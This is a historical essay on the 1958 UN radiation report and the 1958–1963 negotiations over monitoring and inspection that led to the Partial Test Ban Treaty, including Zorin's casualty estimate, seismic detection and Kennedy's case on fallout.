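Zorin included bone cancer, but the working paper has no estimate for it. If bone cancer accounted for the whole difference, there would have to be about 74,000 cases a year. That number is within the range of 6,000 to 170,000 that the American mission had found in a late draft of the report. But three fifths of the Soviet total would then be bone cancers, for which there was very little human evidence.

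The yearly estimates in the same draft are a more likely source of Zorin's figure of 3,750,000. They total between 9,000 and 320,000 cases a year for all three illnesses, or between 270,000 and 9.6 million over thirty years, a range that includes his figure. The highest estimates for leukaemia and genetic defects, 30,000 and 120,000 cases a year, add up to exactly 3,750,000 over 25 years. This leaves out bone cancer, however, so the match may be a coincidence.

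Zorin's figure therefore had a basis in the report, if the published estimates were close to those in the draft. He also said that the tests "could" cause this many cases, which the Committee had not ruled out. But the Committee had given ranges because it could not choose between the assumptions behind them, and by quoting a single number Zorin left out this uncertainty. The phrase "within a single generation" is also misleading, because listeners in 1958 would naturally have thought of the next thirty years. Annex D deals with the most exposed generation, which would be a later one if tests continued and long-lived debris built up on the ground for decades.

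Zorin did not compare the figure with natural radiation, either. With the working paper's highest constants, thirty years of natural radiation would cause about 26 million cases of leukaemia and genetic defects. The same constants therefore gave very high totals for both the tests and the radiation people had always received. This does not excuse the cases due to fallout, which governments could prevent.

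### Resolution 1347 (XIII)

Despite these differences, the delegations agreed that the Committee should continue its work. Twelve of its fifteen members sponsored a resolution to continue it, and the Soviet Union supported the resolution without sponsoring it. They could agree partly because the text contained nothing about nuclear tests. Under the resolution, the UN General Assembly would commend the Committee for a valuable report, urge "all concerned" to take note of the views in it, and call for more data.

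The sponsors also avoided any change to the Committee's mandate. In August, the Secretary-General had submitted a report on ways to widen the Committee's work, including an international monitoring service, an international laboratory, and technical assistance with experts and equipment. South Africa, France and the Soviet Union opposed an expansion, mainly because they thought it would duplicate the work of other agencies. Zorin added that it would distract the Committee from its scientific tasks. Sweden wanted to strengthen the Committee's work on the effects of radiation, but accepted the resolution as a basis for further action.

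Without a monitoring service, the Committee would still depend on what governments chose to measure and send, the weakness India had complained about. The sponsors asked the Committee to consult other agencies and to report to the General Assembly "as appropriate", and set no date for its work to end. The First Committee approved the text unanimously on 8 December, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 13 December as resolution 1347 (XIII).

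## How the negotiations reached a partial ban, 1958 to 1963

In the General Assembly debates of 1958, few delegates disputed that fallout was harmful. The three governments that could end the tests argued mainly about whether each could catch the others cheating. That argument lasted nearly five years and largely determined which tests the treaty banned.

American officials had approached the subject this way even before the 1958 report came out. The President's Science Advisory Committee's *Transmittal of Report* (1958), a White House memorandum of 28 March, introduces three studies on what the United States would lose if all tests stopped, what the Soviet Union would lose, and whether anyone could monitor a halt. None dealt with fallout. In April the President's science advisers concluded that a halt after that summer's tests would keep the United States technically ahead for at least several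 years.

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if others did. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Test Ban Talks* (1958), the Soviet Union had just finished an extensive series of tests, and the American and British plans for spring and summer were already public. The offer therefore required little of the Soviet Union and embarrassed the United States. Burr and Montford (2003) recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that President Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that scientists should first study how to monitor a ban.

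### The Conference of Experts

The scientists met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Those from the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Canada formed a single Western team, while the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania sent separate delegations. Scoville wrote in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for US government readers, that the three smaller Eastern delegations only presented papers that the Soviets had apparently written. Six of the eight countries also had seats on UNSCEAR. India, Japan and Sweden, which had pressed for information on fallout, took no part.

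The experts at the conference had to determine whether a control system could detect violations of a possible agreement to suspend tests. The Soviet delegation spent two days trying to get the West to promise that tests would end if the conference succeeded. The Western team refused, and the Soviets gave way after asking for a day's delay. The experts therefore did not discuss whether the tests should stop, and health was not on their agenda. They considered radioactive debris only as evidence of an explosion.

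They agreed on four main ways to detect a nuclear explosion: pressure waves in air or water, radioactive debris, seismic waves in the ground, and the radio pulse that the explosion's gamma rays produce. How useful each method was depended on where the bomb went off. The table gives their conclusions. A kiloton is the force of a thousand tons of TNT.

| Place of explosion | Main evidence | What the experts concluded |
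|---|---|---|
| Air, up to 10 km | Debris | Ground posts 2,000 to 3,000 km apart would detect one kiloton from fallout 5 to 20 days later |
| Air, up to 30 or perhaps 50 km | Pressure waves | Enough listening posts could locate one kiloton |
| Higher altitudes and space | Gamma rays, neutrons, light, ionised air | Promising methods, but too little experience to recommend any |
| Oceans | Sound in water | Instruments could detect even small explosions 10,000 km away |
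| Deep underground | Seismic waves | Stations could tell most five-kiloton explosions from earthquakes, but few of one kiloton |

Underground tests were hard to distinguish from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, so the ground at every seismic station first moves away from the source. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and the ground first moves away from the source at some stations and toward it at others. A clear first movement toward the source at even one station rules out an explosion, but weak signals are hard to read. The Western scientists therefore wanted at least five stations to receive a strong signal from each event.

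This requirement determined the size of the network. The Western team calculated that identifying underground explosions as small as one kiloton would require about 650 control posts worldwide, while the Soviets proposed 100. When the two sides raised the threshold to five kilotons, the West estimated between 160 and 170 posts and the Soviets 130. The Soviets accepted the Western figure just before the conference ended. About ten ships would supplement the posts.

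In earthquake zones, the posts would be 1,000 kilometres apart. Collecting debris alone would require only a quarter to a ninth as many posts over the same area, so a ban that left out underground tests would need far fewer foreigners on Soviet soil. The experts' plan would have put 15 to 20 posts in the Soviet Union with about 30 specialists each, or 450 to 600 in all, plus support staff.

Even the full network would leave 20 to 100 events a year that nobody could distinguish from earthquakes, each at least as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the site and look for recent tunnels, excavations or traces of equipment. If they were still suspicious, they might have to drill hundreds of feet for a sample of radioactive material.

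The Soviets accepted such inspections in principle, as well as sampling flights over their territory in Soviet aircraft carrying foreign observers. Scoville took these concessions, and the Soviet preference for a system sensitive to one kiloton, as evidence that the Soviets did not plan to cheat. Both sides sometimes argued poorly. The Soviet Nobel laureate Semenov said that some measurements must be wrong because they contradicted his theories. An American cited an explosion that had produced no radio signal, then had to admit that it took place 75 feet underground.

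The conclusions, published as the United Nations' *Report of the Conference of Experts* (1958), had an immediate political effect. In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts Proposing Negotiations*, Eisenhower (1958) welcomed the finding that supervision of a ban was technically possible, and on that basis offered talks and a one-year suspension of tests. He did not mention fallout, health or the Committee's new report. He said a suspension was not in itself a disarmament measure and mattered only if it led to more substantial ones.

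### The moratorium and the new seismic data

The three powers opened negotiations in Geneva on 31 October 1958. The Soviet Union carried out its last tests a few days later, and none of the three tested again for almost three years. This moratorium consisted of separate national promises, without a treaty or inspection, and France made no such promise.

The negotiators disagreed from the start about what to settle first. The Soviet Union wanted all three countries to commit to stop testing and then work out the controls, while the Western powers wanted to agree on the controls first. The Soviet Union also wanted a veto over each on-site inspection, which the United States refused to accept.

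In January 1959 the Americans introduced new evidence from underground tests they had carried out in October 1958. The Conference of Experts had relied heavily on one small underground explosion, the Rainier test of September 1957 in Nevada. The new tests produced weaker seismic waves than the experts had expected for explosions of that size. A weaker signal resembles that of a smaller earthquake, and small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so the same network would leave many more unidentified events for inspectors to check.

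Later that year Albert Latter, Teller's co-author, described a way to hide an explosion by setting off the bomb in the middle of a large underground cavity. The bomb would press more gently on the surrounding rock and send out a weaker seismic wave. Nobody had tried this, but it gave American opponents of a ban another reason to distrust the control system.

The Soviet Union was unwilling to make major changes to a system that its own scientists had helped to design. Sir Michael Wright, a British negotiator, thought this was partly justified. In *The Test Ban Treaty*, a collection of articles introduced by Delcoigne (1973), he recalls that the United States accepted the whole of the experts' report and then went back on essential parts of it. He also defends the scientists, who had to change their advice when the data changed, though this left governments trying to base lasting policy on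 changing advice. According to Burr and Montford, the claim that the experts had significantly understated the difficulty turned out to be wrong.

All of this concerned underground tests, which put little or no fallout into the air. Scientists were no less confident than before that they could detect atmospheric tests, the source of nearly all the doses the Committee had calculated.

### Eisenhower's offer of an atmospheric ban

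In April 1959 Eisenhower proposed banning tests in the atmosphere first. As William Waldegrave, a British minister, explains in the United Nations' *Disarmament* (1988), the ban would have covered tests up to an altitude of 50 kilometres, with a simplified control system and no on-site inspections. The experts had thought they could reliably detect explosions up to roughly that height.

The Soviet Union quickly rejected the offer as inadequate. The proposed ban would have stopped the tests responsible for nearly all the illness that Zorin had warned of four months earlier. It should have appealed to the Soviet Union if fallout was its main concern, but it would have let the United States keep developing weapons underground. The West also had military reasons for its positions. In November 1958 it had voted against an immediate halt to all tests, which would also have stopped the fallout.

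On a visit to Moscow in early 1959, Macmillan tried to save the comprehensive ban by suggesting to Khrushchev that each country accept a small, fixed number of inspections a year, without a veto. The Soviet Union showed interest. The quota would let a government know in advance how many times foreigners could enter its territory, while still allowing the other side to investigate some suspicious events. The negotiators spent much of the next four years arguing over the number.

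In February 1960 the Western powers proposed a ban based on what they now thought the Geneva network could detect. It would cover tests in the atmosphere, in the oceans, in space as far as detection was feasible, and underground if they produced a seismic magnitude above 4.75. American scientists then thought that magnitude corresponded to an explosion of about 20 kilotons. The threshold was a magnitude because seismic stations measure signal strength and can only estimate the size of the explosion.

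The Soviet Union accepted much of this plan but wanted the ban to cover all tests in space. It also wanted a moratorium of four to five years on smaller underground tests while scientists from both sides worked on better detection. The Western powers agreed to a shorter moratorium, to begin only after the treaty was signed. The two sides left the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium to a summit in Paris in May.

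On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed. The incident made it harder for Soviet leaders to accept foreign observers. In April 1961 John F. Kennedy's new administration proposed the first complete draft treaty. It included some changes to the control system to meet Soviet objections, but the Soviet Union reacted negatively.

### The tests of 1961 and 1962

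On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and on 1 September it exploded a bomb in the atmosphere. Burr and Montford write that Khrushchev was under pressure from the Soviet military to end the moratorium. The two sides were also in a crisis over West Berlin. Neither new health evidence nor a failure of detection caused the decision to resume testing.

Two days after that first explosion, Kennedy and Macmillan proposed an immediate ban on atmospheric tests that produced fallout. They gave the danger of contamination as a reason. They asked for no international controls because they considered existing national means of detection adequate. The offer was simpler than Eisenhower's and dealt directly with the health problem. The Soviet Union continued its series of tests.

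Estimates of the number of tests vary. Waldegrave counts fifty Soviet tests by 4 November 1961, while the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), in Delcoigne's collection, counts at least 43 by the United States and the Soviet Union together in the whole year. SIPRI puts the largest, on 30 October, at 58 megatons, but the usual estimate today is 50. Even at 50 megatons, that bomb made up more than half of the roughly 87 megatons exploded in the atmosphere in 1961. It produced relatively little fallout for its size because most of its energy came from fusion.

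The General Assembly had asked the Soviet Union on 27 October not to explode the bomb. The United Nations' *Resolutions Adopted on the Reports of the First Committee* (1961) also includes two resolutions from November, one on continuing the suspension of tests and one on the need for a treaty "under effective international control". The Assembly had been divided over these two approaches in 1958, but in 1961 it adopted both.

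The United States resumed underground tests in mid-September 1961. Macmillan urged Kennedy to hold back from atmospheric tests. At their meeting in Bermuda that December, the Americans argued that the Soviet tests were part of a programme to develop an anti-missile missile and that the United States needed similar tests. The British doubted that such a weapon was feasible. The United States resumed atmospheric tests in the spring of 1962.

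The two years of tests totalled 257 megatons, about as much as nine years of testing at the 1954–1958 average. The linear method in the 1958 working paper gives a range for nine such years, which could cause between 7,400 leukaemia cases on a milk diet and 44,000 on a rice diet. The real number was probably lower, because the paper overestimated long-lived fallout and the largest bomb was mostly fusion. Any of the earlier offers to stop atmospheric tests would have prevented this exposure if all three powers had accepted and kept to it.

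### The Committee's second comprehensive report

UNSCEAR issued its second comprehensive report in September 1962, while the tests were still going on. According to a British review, *The Effects of Ionising Radiations on Human Populations*, the report's subjects included the movement of debris, contamination of food, strontium-90 in human bone and carbon-14. Arthur Upton of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, wrote a summary for cancer researchers, which the Federation of American Scientists (1962) reprinted.

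Some of the new evidence pointed to smaller effects. The members reconsidered the relation between dose and mutation in light of evidence that radiation did less genetic harm when it was received slowly. Studies of children born to survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had found a change in the ratio of boys to girls but no increase in malformations or newborn deaths.

Other findings gave more reason for caution. Some studies suggested that children were more likely to develop leukaemia if their mothers had been X-rayed during pregnancy, although the evidence was inconclusive. Scientists had linked a growing number of human diseases to abnormal chromosomes and found that radiation affected human chromosomes much as it affected those of other species. This finding made animal and plant experiments more relevant to people, but the Committee could not determine from it how many people fallout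 would harm.

The members therefore relied on comparisons with natural radiation. They estimated that the genetically significant dose to all generations from tests up to the end of 1961 equalled less than two years of natural exposure. The figures in the 1958 working paper, including carbon-14, came to 8 to 13 months for tests up to 1958. The two estimates used different methods, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of the 1961 tests. Such comparisons were also harder to turn into a total number of victims like the one Zorin had produced in 1958.

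In 1958 the Committee had referred only to ending contamination from nuclear tests. It now concluded that no effective measures could prevent the harm from worldwide contamination, and that a final end to nuclear tests would therefore benefit present and future generations. The argument from contamination does not support a conclusion about all tests, because a fully contained underground explosion exposes nobody to fallout. The Committee still gave no deadline and left the decision to governments.

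### The General Assembly resolution of November 1962

The Geneva talks between the three powers ended in January 1962. According to the United Nations' *The period of the conference on the discontinuance of Nuclear Weapon tests* (1970), a subcommittee of the new Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee took over their work in March. The full committee had five Western members, five from the Soviet bloc and eight non-aligned ones, though France never took its seat.

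On 27 August 1962, the Western powers presented two draft treaties. One would ban all tests, with international controls and on-site inspections. The other would ban all except underground tests, and each country would rely on its own means of detection. The Soviet Union rejected both on grounds other than health, the first because of its controls and the second because it allowed underground tests.

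In the autumn the General Assembly tried to break the deadlock with a two-part resolution. By the time of the vote, 37 countries, most of them non-aligned, had sponsored part A. The United Nations' *The urgent need for suspension of nuclear and thermo-nuclear tests* (1962) lists Brazil, India, Mexico, Sweden and the United Arab Republic, all members of UNSCEAR, among the early sponsors. Four years earlier in the Assembly, Brazil had voted against an immediate halt to testing, and Mexico and Sweden had abstained.

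According to the United Nations record, Malaya's delegate argued in the debate that ending tests would stop fallout from accumulating and slow the arms race. The United Nations' *First Committee, 1266th Meeting* (1962) shows that delegates finished discussing nuclear tests on 5 November and went straight on to general disarmament. The Assembly voted the next day.

The State Department's *Editorial Note* records the votes on the two disputed paragraphs of part A:

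- **Paragraph 2** asked that all tests "should cease immediately and not later than 1 January 1963". The United States and the United Kingdom were among the ten countries that voted against it.
- **Paragraph 6** applied if the powers had not agreed on a full ban by that date. They should then immediately prohibit tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and suspend underground tests under an interim arrangement. An international scientific commission would provide "adequate assurances" that it could detect and identify seismic events. All ten votes against came from the Soviet bloc.

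Each side had opposed the paragraph that conflicted with its position on inspection. The West would not accept paragraph 2, under which underground tests would end without agreed controls. The Soviet Union resisted the role that paragraph 6 gave to an international commission. The two sides therefore disagreed about how to check a ban underground, not about whether fallout was harmful.

Part A as a whole passed by 75 votes to 0, with 21 abstentions. Part B, an American and British text, called for a ban in all environments with "effective and prompt international verification". It passed by 51 to 10, with 40 abstentions, and the Soviet bloc again cast all the votes against. The 1963 treaty covered the same three environments as paragraph 6 but had no interim arrangement for underground tests.

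### The dispute over the number of inspections

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave both sides a stronger reason to reach an agreement. In December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he could accept 2 or 3 inspections a year. American negotiators had long asked for 20, but the administration now considered 8 to 10 enough to deter cheating. Kennedy was willing to go down to 6 or even 5, but the Soviet Union would not go above 3.

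The gap looks small, but the number affected the odds of catching a violator. According to Burr and Montford, the figure of 20 came from the idea of checking 20 per cent of the unidentified seismic events in Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such events a year. If inspectors chose sites at random, a single secret test would have a 20 per cent chance of a visit with 20 inspections and a 3 per cent chance with 3. For a series of ten tests, spread over enough time that the odds stayed the same for each, the chance of at least one visit would be:

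- 20 inspections a year: 1 − 0.80¹⁰, or about 89 per cent
- 8 inspections a year: 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57 per cent
- 3 inspections a year: 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 per cent

Real inspectors would choose the most suspicious events and so would do better than this, provided they could prove a violation once they arrived. Better instruments would also reduce the number of unidentified events. Partly for these reasons, American officials could lower their demand without giving up deterrence. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, argued that the United States would run a greater risk without a treaty than with one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed, and in April 1963 they still called for tests in all environments to keep American weapons superior.

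Khrushchev objected mainly to having foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union at all. He told the British ambassador that Western scientists who supported inspection were trying to bring spies into the country. He wrote in his memoirs that foreign inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The limits of seismology gave the Americans some reason to suspect secret tests, but Khrushchev had reason for his fear too, because Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society to outside observers.

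### The Moscow talks

In March 1963 Macmillan urged Kennedy to send a personal envoy to Moscow, and on 24 April the two leaders wrote jointly to Khrushchev. In late May, 34 US senators proposed a resolution in favour of a ban that left out underground tests. On 8 June Khrushchev accepted the idea of high-level talks. Two days later Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere again unless others did. Khrushchev praised the speech, and on 2 July he said publicly that he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

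Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, who led the American and British delegations, arrived in Moscow on 15 July still hoping for a comprehensive ban. Khrushchev refused any on-site inspections, so the negotiators turned to the partial ban that the Soviet Union had rejected three times. They agreed on a text in ten days and initialled it on 25 July, eleven days before the signing (Jacobson and Stein, *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, 1966).

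The talks were short, but the drafts differed on several points. The Soviet draft had only two operative articles and would have taken effect only if France joined. Harriman and Hailsham refused this condition because President Charles de Gaulle firmly opposed a test ban, and the Soviets dropped the condition. The Western draft allowed explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation, if all parties agreed. The Soviets objected that this would make other countries suspicious. They also opposed a withdrawal clause, arguing that every state already had the right to withdraw.

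The Americans offered to give up peaceful nuclear explosions in exchange for a withdrawal clause, and this became the basis of the final text. The negotiators then had to find a way for governments that did not recognise each other to join the same treaty. They agreed that a country could join by depositing its ratification in any one of Washington, London or Moscow.

### What the treaty banned

Article I requires each party to prohibit, prevent and refrain from any nuclear explosion at a place under its jurisdiction or control in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, including the high seas. The rule covers peaceful explosions as well as weapons tests. It also prohibits an explosion in any other environment, which in practice means underground, if it "causes radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits" of the country responsible. The text sets no minimum amount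 of debris.

This second rule allows an underground test of any size if its debris stays inside the country, and prohibits it if the debris drifts across a border. Debris that escapes but comes down within the country does not break the rule, even if it exposes the people who live there to radiation.

In the preamble, the parties state that they want "to put an end to the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances". They also say they will continue negotiating to end all test explosions, including those underground. The Asian-African Legal Consultative Committee took the reference to contamination as an official acknowledgement that such tests were harmful. The wording is close to the sentence on ending contamination in the 1958 United Nations report, but the similarity alone does not show that the drafters took it from the report.

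The treaty has no inspectors, control posts or international organisation, and it does not name anyone to decide whether a country has broken it. Each party has to rely on its own evidence. A party can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. France and China refused to join, so the ban did not apply to them. The treaty entered into force on 10 October 1963.

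### Why debris made an atmospheric ban checkable

The fission products that made atmospheric tests a health problem also made them detectable from abroad. A nuclear explosion in the air releases a mixture of radioactive substances that does not occur in nature, and the wind carries it beyond the testing country. Other countries can collect it on their own territory or from aircraft over international waters. In 1949, American aircraft found debris from the first Soviet bomb this way, without Soviet permission.

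Scientists can also estimate from the mixture when the explosion happened, because its components decay at different rates. The ratio of strontium-89 to the much longer-lived strontium-90, for example, falls by about half every 51 days. If the ratio is a quarter of its value in fresh debris, the explosion happened about 102 days earlier. For newer debris, scientists can use substances with shorter half-lives.

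Scoville reports that if other instruments had roughly located an explosion, aircraft could collect samples two to five days afterward, and that these samples gave a close estimate of its time and place. Ground posts took longer and were less accurate. Sampling would also become more effective the longer a ban lasted, because less old fallout would remain in the air to hide a new explosion.

The debris from a well-contained underground test stayed in a small volume of rock in the testing country's territory, where only inspectors with a drill could obtain it. By leaving underground tests out of the ban, the three governments also avoided the hardest detection problem. If an underground test did release debris across a border, other countries could sample it there.

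Even with debris samples, a small test at sea might be hard to attribute to a particular country, and an explosion far out in space would leave no debris in the air to collect. In 1958 the experts had discussed satellites that could detect gamma rays and neutrons, but had no experience with them. The United States launched its first pair of satellites for this purpose, called Vela, on 17 October 1963, a week after the treaty took effect.

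## How much the report contributed to the treaty

In the treaty's preamble, the three governments gave radioactive contamination as one of their reasons for a ban, but they had spent five years arguing mainly about inspection. In its booklet, UNEP credits the 1958 report with providing the scientific basis for the negotiations. This is hard to reconcile with the talks in Geneva, where the disputed science was seismology. The report may still have contributed indirectly, by adding to the pressure on governments to negotiate or by affecting which tests they were willing to give up.

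The most direct evidence comes from Washington in the spring and summer of 1958, when American officials knew roughly what the report would contain and had to decide whether to stop testing.

### The decision in Washington

In late March, Dulles proposed a halt to testing, seven weeks before the American mission to the United Nations warned Washington about the report. He telephoned Eisenhower to suggest announcing that the coming summer's tests would be his administration's last. According to the U.S. State Department's *Record of Telephone Conversation Between Eisenhower and John Foster Dulles*, Dulles had heard credible reports that the Soviet Union was about to announce its own halt. In the department's *Memorandum of Conversation with the President*, he gives much the same reason for a two-year pause. The President's advisers adopted neither of the two papers before them on 24 March.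 *Memorandum for the Record by Goodpaster*, written by the White House aide, records that Strauss telephoned the next day to say Dulles now agreed with him.

Dulles soon moved away from this position. On 26 April a group of disarmament advisers agreed that insisting on the freedom to test made the United States look militaristic and shielded the Soviet Union from pressure over other proposals. By 10 July Eisenhower expected to have to make a political decision soon. Dulles's assistant Joseph Greene (1958) recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles* that the President wanted the AEC to add any tests it really needed to the series then under way.

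Eisenhower had felt this kind of pressure for years. Burr and Montford quote him telling the National Security Council in May 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and that accepting a moratorium could put the Russians on the spot. The 1958 report therefore reached officials who were already looking for a way to stop testing.

Ambassador Lodge expected the report to have influence, though he conceded in a State Department telegram of May 1958 that few of its facts were entirely new and that many came from the US National Academy of Sciences. He said the United Nations' name would give those facts worldwide attention and authority, and that the report would lack the Academy's caveats about Western security.

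Dulles seems to have agreed. On 30 July he told John McCone, who had just succeeded Strauss as chairman of the AEC, that some constructive proposal would be essential by the next General Assembly. One reason, according to a memorandum from the U.S. State Department (1958), was "certain aspects of the prospective UN report of experts". He did not name the report, but he mentioned the Geneva experts separately, so he almost certainly meant the Committee's. This is the clearest sign that the report influenced someone deciding American policy.

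A few days before the release, Dulles met senior officials from the Defense Department, the AEC, the CIA and the White House. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he said he would have to recommend suspending all tests, provided the powers made progress on monitoring and further disarmament. He regretted this because he thought the case for testing was strong. But he said that Japan, India and the governments likely to come to power in Britain and West Germany would not support the United States if it kept testing. He feared that the country would end up "isolated, encircled and strangled".

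The Committee's report came up only when Dulles was discussing the timetable. He said it would appear on Sunday and lead to "distorted but nevertheless unfavorable criticism" of the American position. The Geneva talks would end shortly afterwards, and the General Assembly would open in September. Nobody at the meeting cited a dose or a number of cases. James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, said the problem resulted from the Geneva discussions and "was not one of radiation hazard". Donald Quarles of the Defense Department thought the country would lose militarily from a suspension, but he agreed that by going to Geneva it had in effect committed itself to one if the experts could agree on inspection.

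Eisenhower waited for the Geneva experts to finish before he offered to suspend nuclear tests, which fits Killian's account. Without the UN report, he might have made the offer at about the same time, but with one less argument for it.

These records show that officials expected the report to make testing politically harder, but not that it changed anyone's mind about radiation. The AEC, which had spent years calling fallout harmless, commented favourably on the report when it appeared. McCone had told the August meeting that the enemy emphasised fallout to stop the United States from developing defensive weapons. In his State Department telegram, Lodge recommended that officials speak differently about the hazard, publish worldwide fallout data regularly and deplore any harm to people abroad or in the future, regardless of the American position on testing.

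### Fallout and the form of the ban

Concern about fallout more clearly affected which tests the powers banned, partly through people who wanted to keep testing. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Dulles and the Chairman* records that in May 1958 Strauss told Dulles the United States could announce, if it was politically important, that it would test in future only under conditions that ensured no fallout.

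Two months later Teller and Willard Libby, a chemist and AEC commissioner, developed the idea in a message to McCone, which the U.S. State Department published with Dulles's remarks of 30 July. They proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union each limit the fallout beyond their test sites to the equivalent of one megaton of fission a year, or allow none at all, which would still permit underground tests. They thought this offer would remove "a most powerful objection to continued testing" and warned that without it, public opinion might force the United States to stop testing altogether.

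The ration would have done a good deal to protect public health. Atmospheric tests up to the end of 1962 released about 193 megatons of fission energy. Under the ration's combined limit of two megatons a year, the two countries would have needed almost a century to release as much. But the ration covered only fission, so large "clean" bombs could have kept producing carbon-14.

Dulles liked the proposal at first. By August he had decided that the Soviet Union would refuse it, and that the United States would look bad if the Geneva experts agreed on a monitoring system and the governments then failed to use it. U.S. officials soon returned to the idea. According to the list of documents in the U.S. State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, they discussed Senator Albert Gore's proposal on atmospheric testing in November 1958, and several agencies evaluated it soon afterwards. In April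 1959 Eisenhower offered the Soviet Union a ban on atmospheric tests.

Higuchi gives two reasons why the United States and Britain decided to seek an atmospheric test ban. During the moratorium, the public lost trust in safety assurances, and American opponents of arms control developed underground testing as a way to contain fallout without stopping all tests. New seismic data in January 1959 provided a third reason because it made underground tests look harder to detect. An atmospheric ban addressed both the health objection and the detection problem, so the decision to seek one does not show which mattered more.

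Two details of the final text reveal more about the negotiators' aims. The treaty covers outer space, where a sufficiently distant explosion would contaminate nobody, so fallout was not their only concern. They also prohibited underground explosions whose radioactive debris crosses a border, although such debris makes a test easier to detect. A government interested only in catching violators would have had little reason to want this rule, except perhaps to keep shallow explosions from passing as underground ones. The rule resembles Libby and Teller's second plan.

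None of this can be traced specifically to the Committee. Libby and Teller wrote that people everywhere were greatly concerned about fallout, but people had many reasons for concern besides the Committee's report.

### Petitions, teeth and milk

Much of the public pressure began before the report. The US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held hearings on fallout in 1957. In a Gallup poll that spring, 63 per cent of Americans wanted their country to stop testing hydrogen bombs if all other countries did. In January 1958 Pauling gave the UN Secretary-General a petition against testing from more than 9,000 scientists.

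According to Higuchi, fallout became firmly linked to a test ban in June 1956, when the American and British national reports appeared. The reports were similarly reassuring about genetic damage but differed strongly on the cancer risk from strontium-90. Supporters of arms control in both countries then demanded a halt to testing as a precaution. The British government was already considering accompanying news of its 1957 hydrogen bomb test with an offer to negotiate limits on such tests, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, June 6, 1956* (1956).

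In an oral history from ADST, an association that records the recollections of American diplomats, Alexander Akalovsky remembered pressure in 1958 to stop at least the atmospheric tests. He recalled big demonstrations, especially in England, and fewer in the United States.

After 1958, much of the new evidence that alarmed people was local. The Committee had calculated averages for the world's population and for two hypothetical diets, but people in places such as Minnesota and Wales wanted to know about their own milk. During the moratorium, scientists and citizens in such places tested local food and found unusually contaminated wheat and milk. According to Higuchi, these findings forced officials to admit that their claims of safety lacked a sufficient scientific basis.

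The best-known of these local projects was in St. Louis, where the Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and other residents, began collecting children's milk teeth in 1958 and measuring the strontium-90 in them. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT) Signed* states that the analysis of 300,000 teeth reinforced public pressure to end testing. That total is probably too high for the years before the treaty, because the collection continued until 1970. Children start to lose their milk teeth at about six, so the teeth available by 1963 came from children born no later than about 1957 and could not show the effects of the 1961 and 1962 tests. But sending in a tooth gave parents a personal connection to fallout that the United Nations' tables could not.

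Contaminated milk became a more immediate problem when the tests resumed. Fresh fallout contains iodine-131, which decays quickly, so in the summer of 1962 health officials in Utah had dairies turn some of their milk into products that could be stored until most of the iodine was gone. After eighty days, only about a thousandth of it would be left. Doctors knew that infants who had received 150 rad or more to the thyroid from medical treatment sometimes developed thyroid cancer (for X-rays, a rad is about the same as a rem). They were uncertain whether the much smaller doses from milk could also cause cancer.

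Higuchi writes that American and British officials deepened public distrust by refusing to take countermeasures against the contamination, and that campaigners put milk and children at the centre of their case. The 1958 report contained little that campaigners could use on this point, because its specialists had only a crude estimate for short-lived fallout.

Eisenhower created the Federal Radiation Council in 1959 to advise the President on radiation. In a 1962 report that FAS quoted, the Council concluded that testing through 1961 had raised the normal risks to health "by small amounts". It expected some genetic effects but thought leukaemia and other cancers more speculative. The Committee had written something similar in 1958, so Kennedy could have learned much the same from his own advisers as from the United Nations.

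Opinion polls are also uncertain evidence of cause and effect, because the public often followed its government. Early in 1962, soon after the Soviet tests, most Americans told Gallup they favoured resuming atmospheric tests. By September 1963, after Kennedy had campaigned for the treaty, about 80 per cent supported it.

### What Kennedy and the Senate made of fallout

Kennedy defended the treaty on television on 26 July 1963, the day after the negotiators initialled it. He said it could reduce tension, help free the world from the dangers of fallout, discourage the spread of nuclear weapons, and limit the arms race in a way that made the United States safer.

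Kennedy conceded that the number of children with bone cancer or leukaemia from fallout might seem statistically small compared with natural health hazards. But he said that fallout was "not a natural health hazard" and "not a statistical issue", and that the loss of even one life, or the malformation of one baby born long after his listeners had died, should concern everyone.

Kennedy was replying to the argument, made by officials since 1956, that fallout added only a few per cent to natural radiation. His reply also resembles the Committee's remark that the hazards were beyond the control of the people exposed to them. His argument works only if small doses do some harm. The Committee had left this open for leukaemia, but Kennedy made no distinction between leukaemia and inherited defects. Pauling and the Federation of American Scientists had used similar reasoning in 1957, so the resemblance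 is weak evidence that Kennedy or his speechwriters drew on the Committee. The speech is better evidence that Kennedy, who wanted the treaty for several reasons, thought fallout would help him win support for it.

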